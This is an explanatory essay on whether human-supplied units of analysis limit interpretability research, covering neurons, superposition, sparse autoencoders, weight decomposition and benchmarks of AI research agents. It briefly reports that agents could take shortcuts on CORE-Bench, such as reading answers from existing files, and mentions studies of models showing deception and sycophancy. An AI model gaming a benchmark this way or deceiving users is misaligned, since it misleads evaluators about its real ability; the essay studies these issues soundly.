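# Signs That Human Concepts Are Ceasing to Be the Bottleneck in Interpretability Research

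## How interpretability came by its units of analysis

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. Because engineers write the training process but not the weights, a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for one by splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals by experiment.

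A unit of analysis is the kind of part researchers use to explain a model, much as an anatomist may describe a body in terms of organs or cells. Someone has to choose these units, and so far people have made nearly all of the choices. AI systems now run many of the experiments and may have begun to supply the units as well, but this is hard to judge without knowing what the units are and how people arrived at them.

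### Neurons and directions

The obvious unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function and outputs one number, its activation. In the early 2010s researchers studied a neuron by finding the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. If the images all showed dog snouts, researchers called the neuron a snout detector.

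In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cast doubt on this practice. They ran the usual search on a network that recognises handwritten digits, then repeated it for random mixtures of neurons. Such a mixture is a direction. If the activations of a layer's neurons are the coordinates of a point in space, each neuron is one axis, and a weighted sum of several neurons is a direction at an angle to those axes. The top images for a random direction resembled one another as much as the top images for a single neuron did. Szegedy and colleagues found the same with AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole, and pointed to similar work by Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors, the lists of numbers by which networks represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and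 adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction.

This result weakened the case for treating neurons as the unit of analysis, but it gave little support for using directions instead. If a random direction looks as meaningful as a neuron, inspecting the images that activate each most strongly may be a weak test of meaning.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the study of directions an explicit programme. They proposed that the fundamental unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, and that features correspond to directions. Often the direction is a single neuron. Features joined by weights form a circuit. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one circuit detects a car by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The neuron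 was inadequate as a unit because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, as one in InceptionV1 did to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between them are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Cellular biology, they wrote, "isn't just more careful zoology", and they hoped for a change like the one the microscope brought to biology.

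### Three concepts in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines why a network would mix cats with cars, using networks small enough to observe this directly. The researchers made artificial inputs from known features, which the network had to represent in fewer dimensions than there were features. With five features, two dimensions and every feature usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They also found triangles, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

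Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, A, B and C. Its activations are (1, 0) when A is present, (-0.5, 0.87) when B is present, and (-0.5, -0.87) when C is present. We can measure how far an activation points along a concept's direction by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along A | Along B | Along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
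| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| B | -0.5 | 0.87 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| C | -0.5 | -0.87 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has no single meaning, because it responds to all three concepts. A reading of -0.5 could come from B, C, or half of each. The readings along the three directions are much easier to interpret. If negative numbers are replaced by zero, as happens at each layer in many networks, each of the top three rows has exactly one nonzero number left, under the right concept. However, two concepts together come out at half strength, and all three together cancel and look like an empty input. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when concepts seldom occur together, which fits what Elhage and colleagues saw when they made their features rarer.

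Suppose a researcher who thinks in neurons records neuron 1 on a million more inputs. The averages become more exact, but the column is otherwise unchanged. Another million inputs for neuron 2 do the same for the next column. Together the two columns contain everything needed to find the triangle, but a researcher who plots them against each other is already treating the pair, rather than the single neuron, as the thing to explain. No number of further experiments on single neurons amounts to that change of unit, though they can give people a reason to want another unit, as the cat-and-car neuron did.

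Researchers disagree about how closely real networks resemble the triangle. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* argued for going back to neurons.

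### Learned lists of features

The right directions are known in advance in the triangle but not in a real layer, where there are infinitely many candidates. One possible way to avoid choosing among them was to keep the neuron as the unit and train networks whose neurons each respond to a single concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* and gave it up, for a reason that a one-neuron network illustrates. Suppose the neuron is either on or off, and four equally common concepts each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the network gets that word right and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two concepts, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for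 two concepts, even without superposition.

Bricken and colleagues turned instead to the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. In symbols,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the layer's activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the input in question. Training penalises the gap between the two sides, and it also penalises the total of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The directions come out of the training. People choose the length of the list and the weight of the penalty.

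In "Towards Monosemanticity", Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used 8 billion samples of the layer's activations to learn lists of features of various lengths, and examined a list of 4,096 in detail. Most of the features in that list were easier to interpret than the neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had independently pursued the same method.

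The choice of unit also affects how large a circuit looks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher at OpenAI, cites a 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour, working out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. OpenAI's later circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A single head in the older circuit has 64 channels. The post acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the later circuits come from networks that OpenAI trained specially to be easy to interpret.

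*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) contradicted the earlier idea that a long enough list might contain the true features. Canonical here means unique, complete and atomic. Atomic units do not split into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with lists from 768 to 98,304 features long. Adding some features from a longer list improved a shorter one, so the shorter list had been incomplete. They then trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

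The sparsity penalty explains much of why a longer list of features can contain combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features covers them, with two active for a blue square. A list of nine can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active for a blue square. The penalty is on the total strength of active features, so it favours the longer list. Researchers chose sparsity as a proxy for meaningfulness, but beyond some list length, sparser features are no longer more meaningful. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the length that suits the task, and say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

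Some researchers had already doubted that the direction was the right unit of analysis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed polytopes instead, which are regions of activation space where a network behaves as a linear function.

### Splitting the weights

The next proposal, from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, responds to the faults of learned lists by looking for mechanisms in the weights instead of the activations. They observe that a neuron-by-neuron description of the weights is perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and made of polysemantic parts. They want components that add up to the network's actual weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. For example, the weights behind the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over several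 layers and still form one direction in the space of all weights. Deleting that direction should affect only the inputs that depend on the fact. With this method, they recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They object to feature lists because a list imitates a layer with functions of a different form from the layer's own, which makes it hard to get from the list back to the weights that an engineer might want to edit. They instead write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. For any given input, switching off any combination of the unneeded matrices must leave the result unchanged, even the combination that a deliberate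 search finds most damaging. They used these matrices to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

Researchers have since used the older unit, the activation feature, to help identify the newer one, the weight component. The same weights can be decomposed in many ways, so Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each weight component to the activation features at its input or output. Their method works on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

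A few people did much of this work. Lee Sharkey, for instance, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers by Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues, as well as the paper that criticized learned lists.

### What an agent could contribute

Researchers have not settled on any of these units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, lists how to divide up a network as one of the field's unsolved problems and notes that "feature" still lacks an agreed definition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed at a full decomposition, has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months and towards other levels of abstraction.

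The review by Sharkey and colleagues divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. These three steps are a convenient way to sort what a research agent might do. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and experiments. Given the two-neuron layer above, an agent might run an experiment by recording neuron 1 on a million more inputs. It might also hypothesize, correctly, that negative readings of neuron 1 mean either B or C, and present B alone to check. That hypothesis is still stated in terms of neurons. The agent would have proposed a new unit if it had suggested explaining the layer in directions when everyone else was explaining it in neurons.

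New findings are easy to mistake for new units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that no person listed beforehand. Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that nobody had predicted. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects. In both cases, people had already decided what kind of thing to look for. A new unit also doesn't have to be one that people find natural. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that may have no natural human description, so an agent could propose a unit that works but that its readers have no word for.

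Agents already take part in this research. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons as the unit of analysis themselves, then used an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, as well as a simple similarity search, to pick out neurons relevant to a safety task.

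## What it means for human concepts to be the bottleneck

Shone and Dunlap's agent searched among neurons because two people had chosen them. From this we know who supplied the unit, but not whether the lack of one had been slowing the research. Interpretability research needs computing power, code, people to check results, and conceptual input, which means the units, the questions and the standards by which researchers judge an explanation. Human concepts are the bottleneck if, given the present supply of each input, a little more conceptual input would speed up research more than a little more of anything else.

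### Where concepts enter a project

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that researchers at AI companies do. O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and sorts the tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating findings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same categories to classify the work of the company's own agents.

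Suppose a team wants to know how a language model recognises Portuguese. The team decides the question is worth a month, designs a comparison between Portuguese texts and others, writes code to record activations, runs it, analyses which parts of the network responded, and writes a paper. The choice between studying neurons and studying features comes up at the design stage, but it also determines what the code records and what the analysis can find. Conceptual input therefore has no category of its own, and the hours spent on it would be hard to count. The researchers quoted in an earlier study, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, came closer to separating it out when they distinguished planning a research direction from planning an experiment in detail.

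Agents can be nearly independent in one kind of research work and dependent on people in another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a model for mathematics and search, rates AI autonomy in that project on a five-level scale. Running experiments reached level four, at which AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level two and never rose above three.

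Epoch AI cautions that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case its list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

### How much faster experiments help

Suppose a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s. The project as a whole therefore goes

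1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967.

In an invented project, people spend 16 weeks on experiments and 4 on conceptual work. Experiments are 80% of the total, so p is 0.8. In case A, agents make the experiments ten times faster, and the project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if the experiments were instant, the project would go only five times as fast, because the four weeks of conceptual work would remain. In case B, agents also cut the conceptual work to one week. Case C is the same as A, except that people spend five weeks checking what the agents produced.

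| Case | Experiments (weeks) | Concepts (weeks) | Checking (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Concepts' share | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 20% | Experiments |
| A | 1.6 | 4 | 0 | 5.6 | 71% | Concepts |
| B | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 38% | Experiments |
| C | 1.6 | 4 | 5 | 10.6 | 38% | Checking |

The last column shows the input that would save the most time if it became twice as fast. In case A, for example, doubling the speed of conceptual work saves two weeks, and doubling the speed of experiments saves less than one week.

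In case A, conceptual work rises from 20% of the project to 71%, although people do the same amount of it as before. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking a growing share of researchers' effort. In both B and C, the share falls to 38% and concepts stop being the bottleneck. But in case C people still supply every concept, and the share is lower only because checking has become scarcer. *When AI builds itself* describes a real instance at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. So a fall in the share of time people spend on conceptual work does not show that agents are supplying the concepts.

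Even case B is ambiguous. The agents might have proposed the unit, or they might have found the relevant papers in an afternoon and left a person to choose a unit by the end of the week. Counting the weeks in a single project can also miss the time it took to develop a concept. Many later projects have used sparse autoencoder features without spending any time inventing them. Anthropic similarly says that in AI research generally, paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. An agent could do all of that incremental work without helping to produce the paradigm-shifting ideas.

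Amdahl's law also leaves out how a laboratory would respond to cheaper experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can move its budget to the tasks that remain slow. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can also spend 50% more on the remaining tasks, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. Much larger gains require AI to take over the human tasks. If it took over 90% of them, again with unlimited productivity, research could go up to 225 times as fast.

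These figures depend on how well one input can stand in for another. In the model, progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task. If θ were 1, this would be the ordinary average, and a huge output on one task would make up for a tiny output on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which corresponds to Amdahl's law. With two equally important tasks, making one infinitely productive then only doubles the result. Jones cites estimates of about −1 for the median scientific field, though they come from differences among the people doing the research and not from differences among machines.

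An interpretability lab that can quickly test a thousand crude ideas may not need good concepts to choose its experiments. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, one contributor grants that excellent choices of experiments can partly make up for slow execution, but maintains that the slowest step still limits the whole process. If fast execution can likewise make up for mediocre choices, human concepts could become less important before any AI agent proposes a good one.

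### Whether ideas can be separated from execution

A researcher could reasonably object that real projects don't divide into experiments and conceptual work as neatly as the invented one does, because people get ideas from results, as they did from the neuron that responded to both cats and cars.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) gives some support to this objection. It used agents to look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In early trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than letting agents develop ideas as they went, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

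Experts also struggle to judge an idea before somebody has carried it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.4 overall and the experts' ideas 4.6. Then 43 researchers each spent about a hundred hours turning one randomly assigned idea into a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from gave the agent's projects an average of 3.4 and the experts' projects 4.0. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be chance, but scores for the agent's ideas clearly fell further.

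The design of this study is also the best reply to the objection. Si and colleagues varied the source of the idea, forbade substantial changes to the method, and kept the rest of the procedure the same, so nobody had to decide how many of the hundred hours counted as thinking. Reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger fall. This approach is still useful even though the model is long out of date, but it requires an idea specific enough for someone else to carry out. Si and colleagues dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to work out the method themselves.

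### Research with and without a human concept

The same approach gives a stronger test than counting weeks. Researchers can run a project twice, once with a human-supplied concept and once without, keeping the agents, the amount of compute and the scoring the same. The difference in results shows how much the concept helped those agents on that task.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar comparison. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas. The team started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs reached similar scores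 across seven kinds of fault.

This is decent evidence that those agents did not need a starting idea from an experienced researcher, but much weaker evidence that they did not need human concepts. Both groups began with a survey of published methods, so Chen and colleagues say the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach from the literature. In a single sycophancy run without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had it. One run proves little, but the drop suggests that the literature helped. The instructions also allowed agents to abandon the human idea after a fair try, so some runs from both groups may have ended up with similar methods.

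Wen and colleagues got the opposite result with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Nine agents that each started with a different, loosely worded direction improved faster and finished higher than nine agents that started with none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches. The directions may have helped mainly by leading the agents to try different approaches, in which case their variety mattered more than their content. But Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas and saw no benefit. The studies differ in model, task and setup, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. A result from this kind of test applies to a particular agent and task, and may not hold for the next model.

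The two-neuron layer described earlier shows how the test might work in interpretability. Suppose researchers give one agent the idea of directions, withhold it from another, and ask both to identify which concept is present. If only one concept is present at a time, the second agent could get a perfect score by answering A when neuron 1 is positive, and otherwise B when neuron 2 is positive and C when it is negative. But if A and B are present together, this rule gives only A, while the readings along the directions show A and B equally. The test would therefore have to include pairs of concepts to show that the idea of directions is useful.

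Matching results would therefore show that the agent did not need the human concept for that task, but not that it had found a new one. To learn that, researchers would have to look at what the agent used instead. Withholding the concept would also be difficult, because current models have probably read about directions during training.

### A scale of contribution

The scale below ranks an agent's contributions from the least conceptual input to the most, starting with carrying out instructions and ending with changing how other researchers describe networks. Contributions higher on the scale are not necessarily more useful, since explaining a million features may be worth more than inventing a unit that nobody needs.

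1. The agent runs an experiment that people have specified. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a pipeline in which language models write and score explanations of sparse autoencoder features. They estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The models here are barely agents, as people designed the procedure that they follow.

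2. The agent designs the experiment. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, give an agent a concept, such as Portuguese, and a fixed list of 131,072 features. The agent writes its own test texts to find the feature that best matches the concept. The hidden evaluation includes English texts about Portuguese, which catch features that respond to the topic instead of the language. The best agents found features that passed this kind of check almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 93 against 99. They did much worse at finding features that could push the model's output towards the concept, scoring 31 against 58.

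3. The agent forms a hypothesis in units that people have given it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tries to explain what each component of a known circuit does, designing experiments and refining its account as it goes. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), similarly proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it and revises it. The hypotheses may be new, but they are about components and features.

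4. The agent adjusts a known kind of unit. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark with about 16,000 known features. Claude raised the F1 score, which here measures how accurately the learned features detect the true ones, from 0.88 to 0.97. It found a 2010 algorithm that the researcher had never heard of and used it to refine the autoencoder's estimates over several steps. Many of the other improvements came from the researcher's hints or existing code, and the researcher has not confirmed the gains on real language models. The unit was still a feature from a learned list.

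5. The agent proposes a new kind of unit, as Braun and colleagues did with their weight components. Attempts to make machines invent concepts are much older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points to AM and EURISKO, programs that Douglas Lenat described in 1977 and 1983, which explored how to generate concepts as well as conjectures. King considers it still unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

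6. Other researchers take up the new unit. Sparse autoencoder features reached this point after people proposed them. EleutherAI built tools to explain them, Google DeepMind published ready-made lists for its Gemma models, and Tan and colleagues in China built a benchmark on those lists. An agent's unit would reach the same point when researchers with no part in the original work began to state their own explanations in it.

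## What replication and optimisation benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks are better at measuring how well agents run experiments that people have specified than at measuring anything higher on this scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. In a replication benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce the results of a published paper. In an optimisation benchmark, it tries to improve a working program on some numerical measure, such as running time. Some tests provide a study's complete code, while others provide little more than a starting program and a score to raise.

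### Rerunning existing code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) gives agents the most help. It contains 270 tasks at three levels of difficulty, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, its data and a file of notes from the authors. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

Anthropic puts the success rate of AI systems on the benchmark at roughly 20% in 2024, and says they saturated it, scoring close to 100%, fifteen months later. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still listed GPT-5 at 26.7% on the hardest level in October 2025. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues checked whether the later high scores were real in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They found 15 errors in the tasks, and 20 tasks in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from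 an existing file. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100%, and the next four each missed one.

Scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the corrected tasks with CORE-Bench's own scaffold and 95% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So a low benchmark score may only mean that nobody has tried a good scaffold yet.

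These tasks are also easier than ordinary reproduction, because CORE-Bench takes its papers from a website whose code is already known to run. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), more than half of results in some fields fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, in which people working with an agent finished about twice as fast as people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, since a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit. It is still far below the tenfold speed-up in the invented project above, although a person stayed involved throughout in the experiment.

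In CORE-Bench, the agent doesn't choose the unit of analysis. If a paper were about interpretability, its code would already record neurons or train a sparse autoencoder, and the agent would only have to get the code to run.

### Replicating a paper from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The papers came from those that a leading conference had selected for special presentation in 2024. Each had to report a substantial experiment that could run on a single machine, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The benchmark excluded pure theory papers, position papers and papers that mainly presented new software. These criteria would also have ruled out a paper that proposed a new unit of analysis without a substantial experiment.

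The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from its authors, and a computer with a graphics processor (GPU) and internet access. It may not look at the authors' code. It has to write a program that carries out the paper's experiments, and in the first tests it had up to 12 hours. Starace and colleagues then ran the program on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

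To grade the results, they wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors. A rubric is a tree that divides "the paper has been reproduced" into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics end in 8,316 items, each of which an attempt either passes or fails. Some items check the code, some check that an experiment ran, and some check that the results match the paper's. The score of each branch is a weighted average,

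score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of each part and wᵢ is its importance. For example, suppose a branch has one part of weight 1, which the agent completes, and another of weight 3, which it half completes. The branch scores (1 + 1.5) / 4, or 62.5%.

One of the papers introduces functional reward encodings, a way of summarising the goal that a reinforcement learning agent should pursue. Its rubric divides the implementation of the method into parts, including the encoder network, and divides those parts into items. One encoder item requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round it down. An agent that passes this item has built part of the paper's concept to the paper's specification.

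Grading an attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, do it for about $66 per paper. The model grades each requirement after reading the paper and the most relevant files. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21% on average. It scored 35% on the code items, but less than 2% on running the experiments and less than 1% on matching the results. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning also attempted four of the papers, with three people trying each paper. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The best human attempts scored only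 9% on matching results, so much of the score for both people and models was partial credit.

Those models are long out of date. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported average scores of 34% for its system, AiScientist, and 29% for Codex with GPT-5.5. AiScientist cost about $12 per paper, while a 12-hour run with o1 had cost about $400. The scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, because the agents had 24 hours and a different model graded their work.

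Agents can therefore do part of a study cheaply from its description, but even AiScientist earned only about a third of the available credit. The same models may be capable of more with a better scaffold, given how much the scaffold mattered on CORE-Bench. But the PaperBench papers and most of their original code have been online since 2024, so newer models may have memorised some of the answers in training.

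### An interpretability paper in PaperBench

One of the 20 papers is about interpretability. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how a form of safety training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes GPT-2 write less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. They found that it hardly changed the parts of the network that promote toxic words, but the model learned to avoid activating those parts.

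Their explanation relies on value vectors. A neuron in a GPT-2 layer adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the layer's output. That list is the neuron's value vector, and it represents a direction in activation space. The table lists the main steps an agent has to replicate.

| Step in the paper | What the paper already supplies | What is left for the agent |
|---|---|---|
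| Train a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activations | The unit: toxicity as a direction | Prepare the data and train the classifier |
| Find the value vectors closest to that direction | The unit: value vectors | Compute the similarities and rank the vectors |
| Subtract these vectors while the model writes | The standard of evidence: removing a cause of toxicity should reduce it | Write the intervention and measure toxicity |
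| Compare GPT-2 before and after DPO | The question: did training remove the vectors or bypass them? | Train the model and compare weights and activations |

The rubric for this paper has 96 items, with 36 on code, 44 on running it and 16 on results. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 46%, its fourth-best result among the 20 papers. In 2025, o1 averaged 30% on the same paper with its better scaffold, though its three runs ranged from 20% to 44%.

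A score of 100% would show that an agent could carry out the entire study, but not that it could have thought of looking at value vectors. An agent with a better idea might even score lower. Suppose an agent used weight components, the newer unit that Braun and colleagues proposed, instead of value vectors to explain the effect of DPO. It would lose marks for every step of the original that it left out, even if its explanation were simpler and more accurate.

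The agent still makes some decisions. It never sees the rubric, so it has to work out which results matter most. Chen, Chen and colleagues observe that a paper rarely settles every detail of implementation, so an agent may have to choose a learning rate or decide how to clean a dataset. These are experimental design decisions, and the agent makes them after the paper has fixed the units. *NatureBench* (2026) describes the same limit in paper-based benchmarks more generally, whose targets include reproducing, reviewing or rediscovering known findings.

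### Raising a score

Optimisation benchmarks don't require the agent to follow anyone's paper. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built *RE-Bench* (2024) at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It has seven environments, each with a starting program or model and a score to improve:

- make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster;
- make a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, run faster;
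- repair a language model whose table of word representations has been scrambled;
- predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments;
- build a language model without using division or exponentiation;
- train GPT-2 to answer questions;
- write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust.

METR set the scale so that the starting point in each environment scores 0 and a strong solution by its own staff scores 1. It recruited 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%.

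How the agents compared with the experts depended on the time available. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were split across several attempts, and only the best one counted, so part of the experts' advantage may have come from different people trying different approaches. Starace and colleagues saw a similar pattern on PaperBench, where o1 led early and then stopped improving.

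The best recent models now succeed at most of the tasks in RE-Bench and MLE-bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses run logs released by METR, reports success rates of 9% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count each run as a success or a failure, so they cannot be compared directly with the experts' original scores. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

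OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five current tests of a model's ability to improve AI, and people set the target in all of them. In one, the agent has to speed up the training of a small language model. Its score is

(baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

with a minimum of 0. The best human solution scores 72%, which means that training takes 28% of the original time. Another test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78%. This test also includes six tasks in which the model has to find misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. That leaves more for the model to work out, but OpenAI's researchers had already found the problems and knew what a correct answer looked like.

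High scores on tests like these are good evidence that well-specified experiments are becoming easy to run. In the invented project, that change alone was enough to make either concepts or checking the bottleneck, even though people still supplied every concept. We would therefore expect scores on optimisation benchmarks to rise both before and after agents begin to supply concepts.

### Room for new methods

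A defender of optimisation benchmarks could reply that an agent can use any method to improve its score, including one that nobody has thought of. If the agent keeps beating experts, some of its solutions may contain new ideas.

*RE-Bench* gives this reply some support. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of METR's human experts did, so agents could already find unusually good solutions in 2024. But programmers make kernels faster by reorganising how a calculation uses the GPU's memory and processors, and an agent can find an excellent arrangement without changing how anyone thinks about kernels.

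The ban on division and exponentiation comes closer to requiring a new idea. Almost all large language models are transformers, which use both operations to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, so a good solution has to depart from the usual design. METR found that agents tended to keep adjusting transformers even though these worked badly under the ban. Claude Opus 4.6's 97% success rate suggests that later agents can get past this difficulty, but we can't tell from it whether they invented a design or recalled one from the literature, which describes many alternatives to the transformer.

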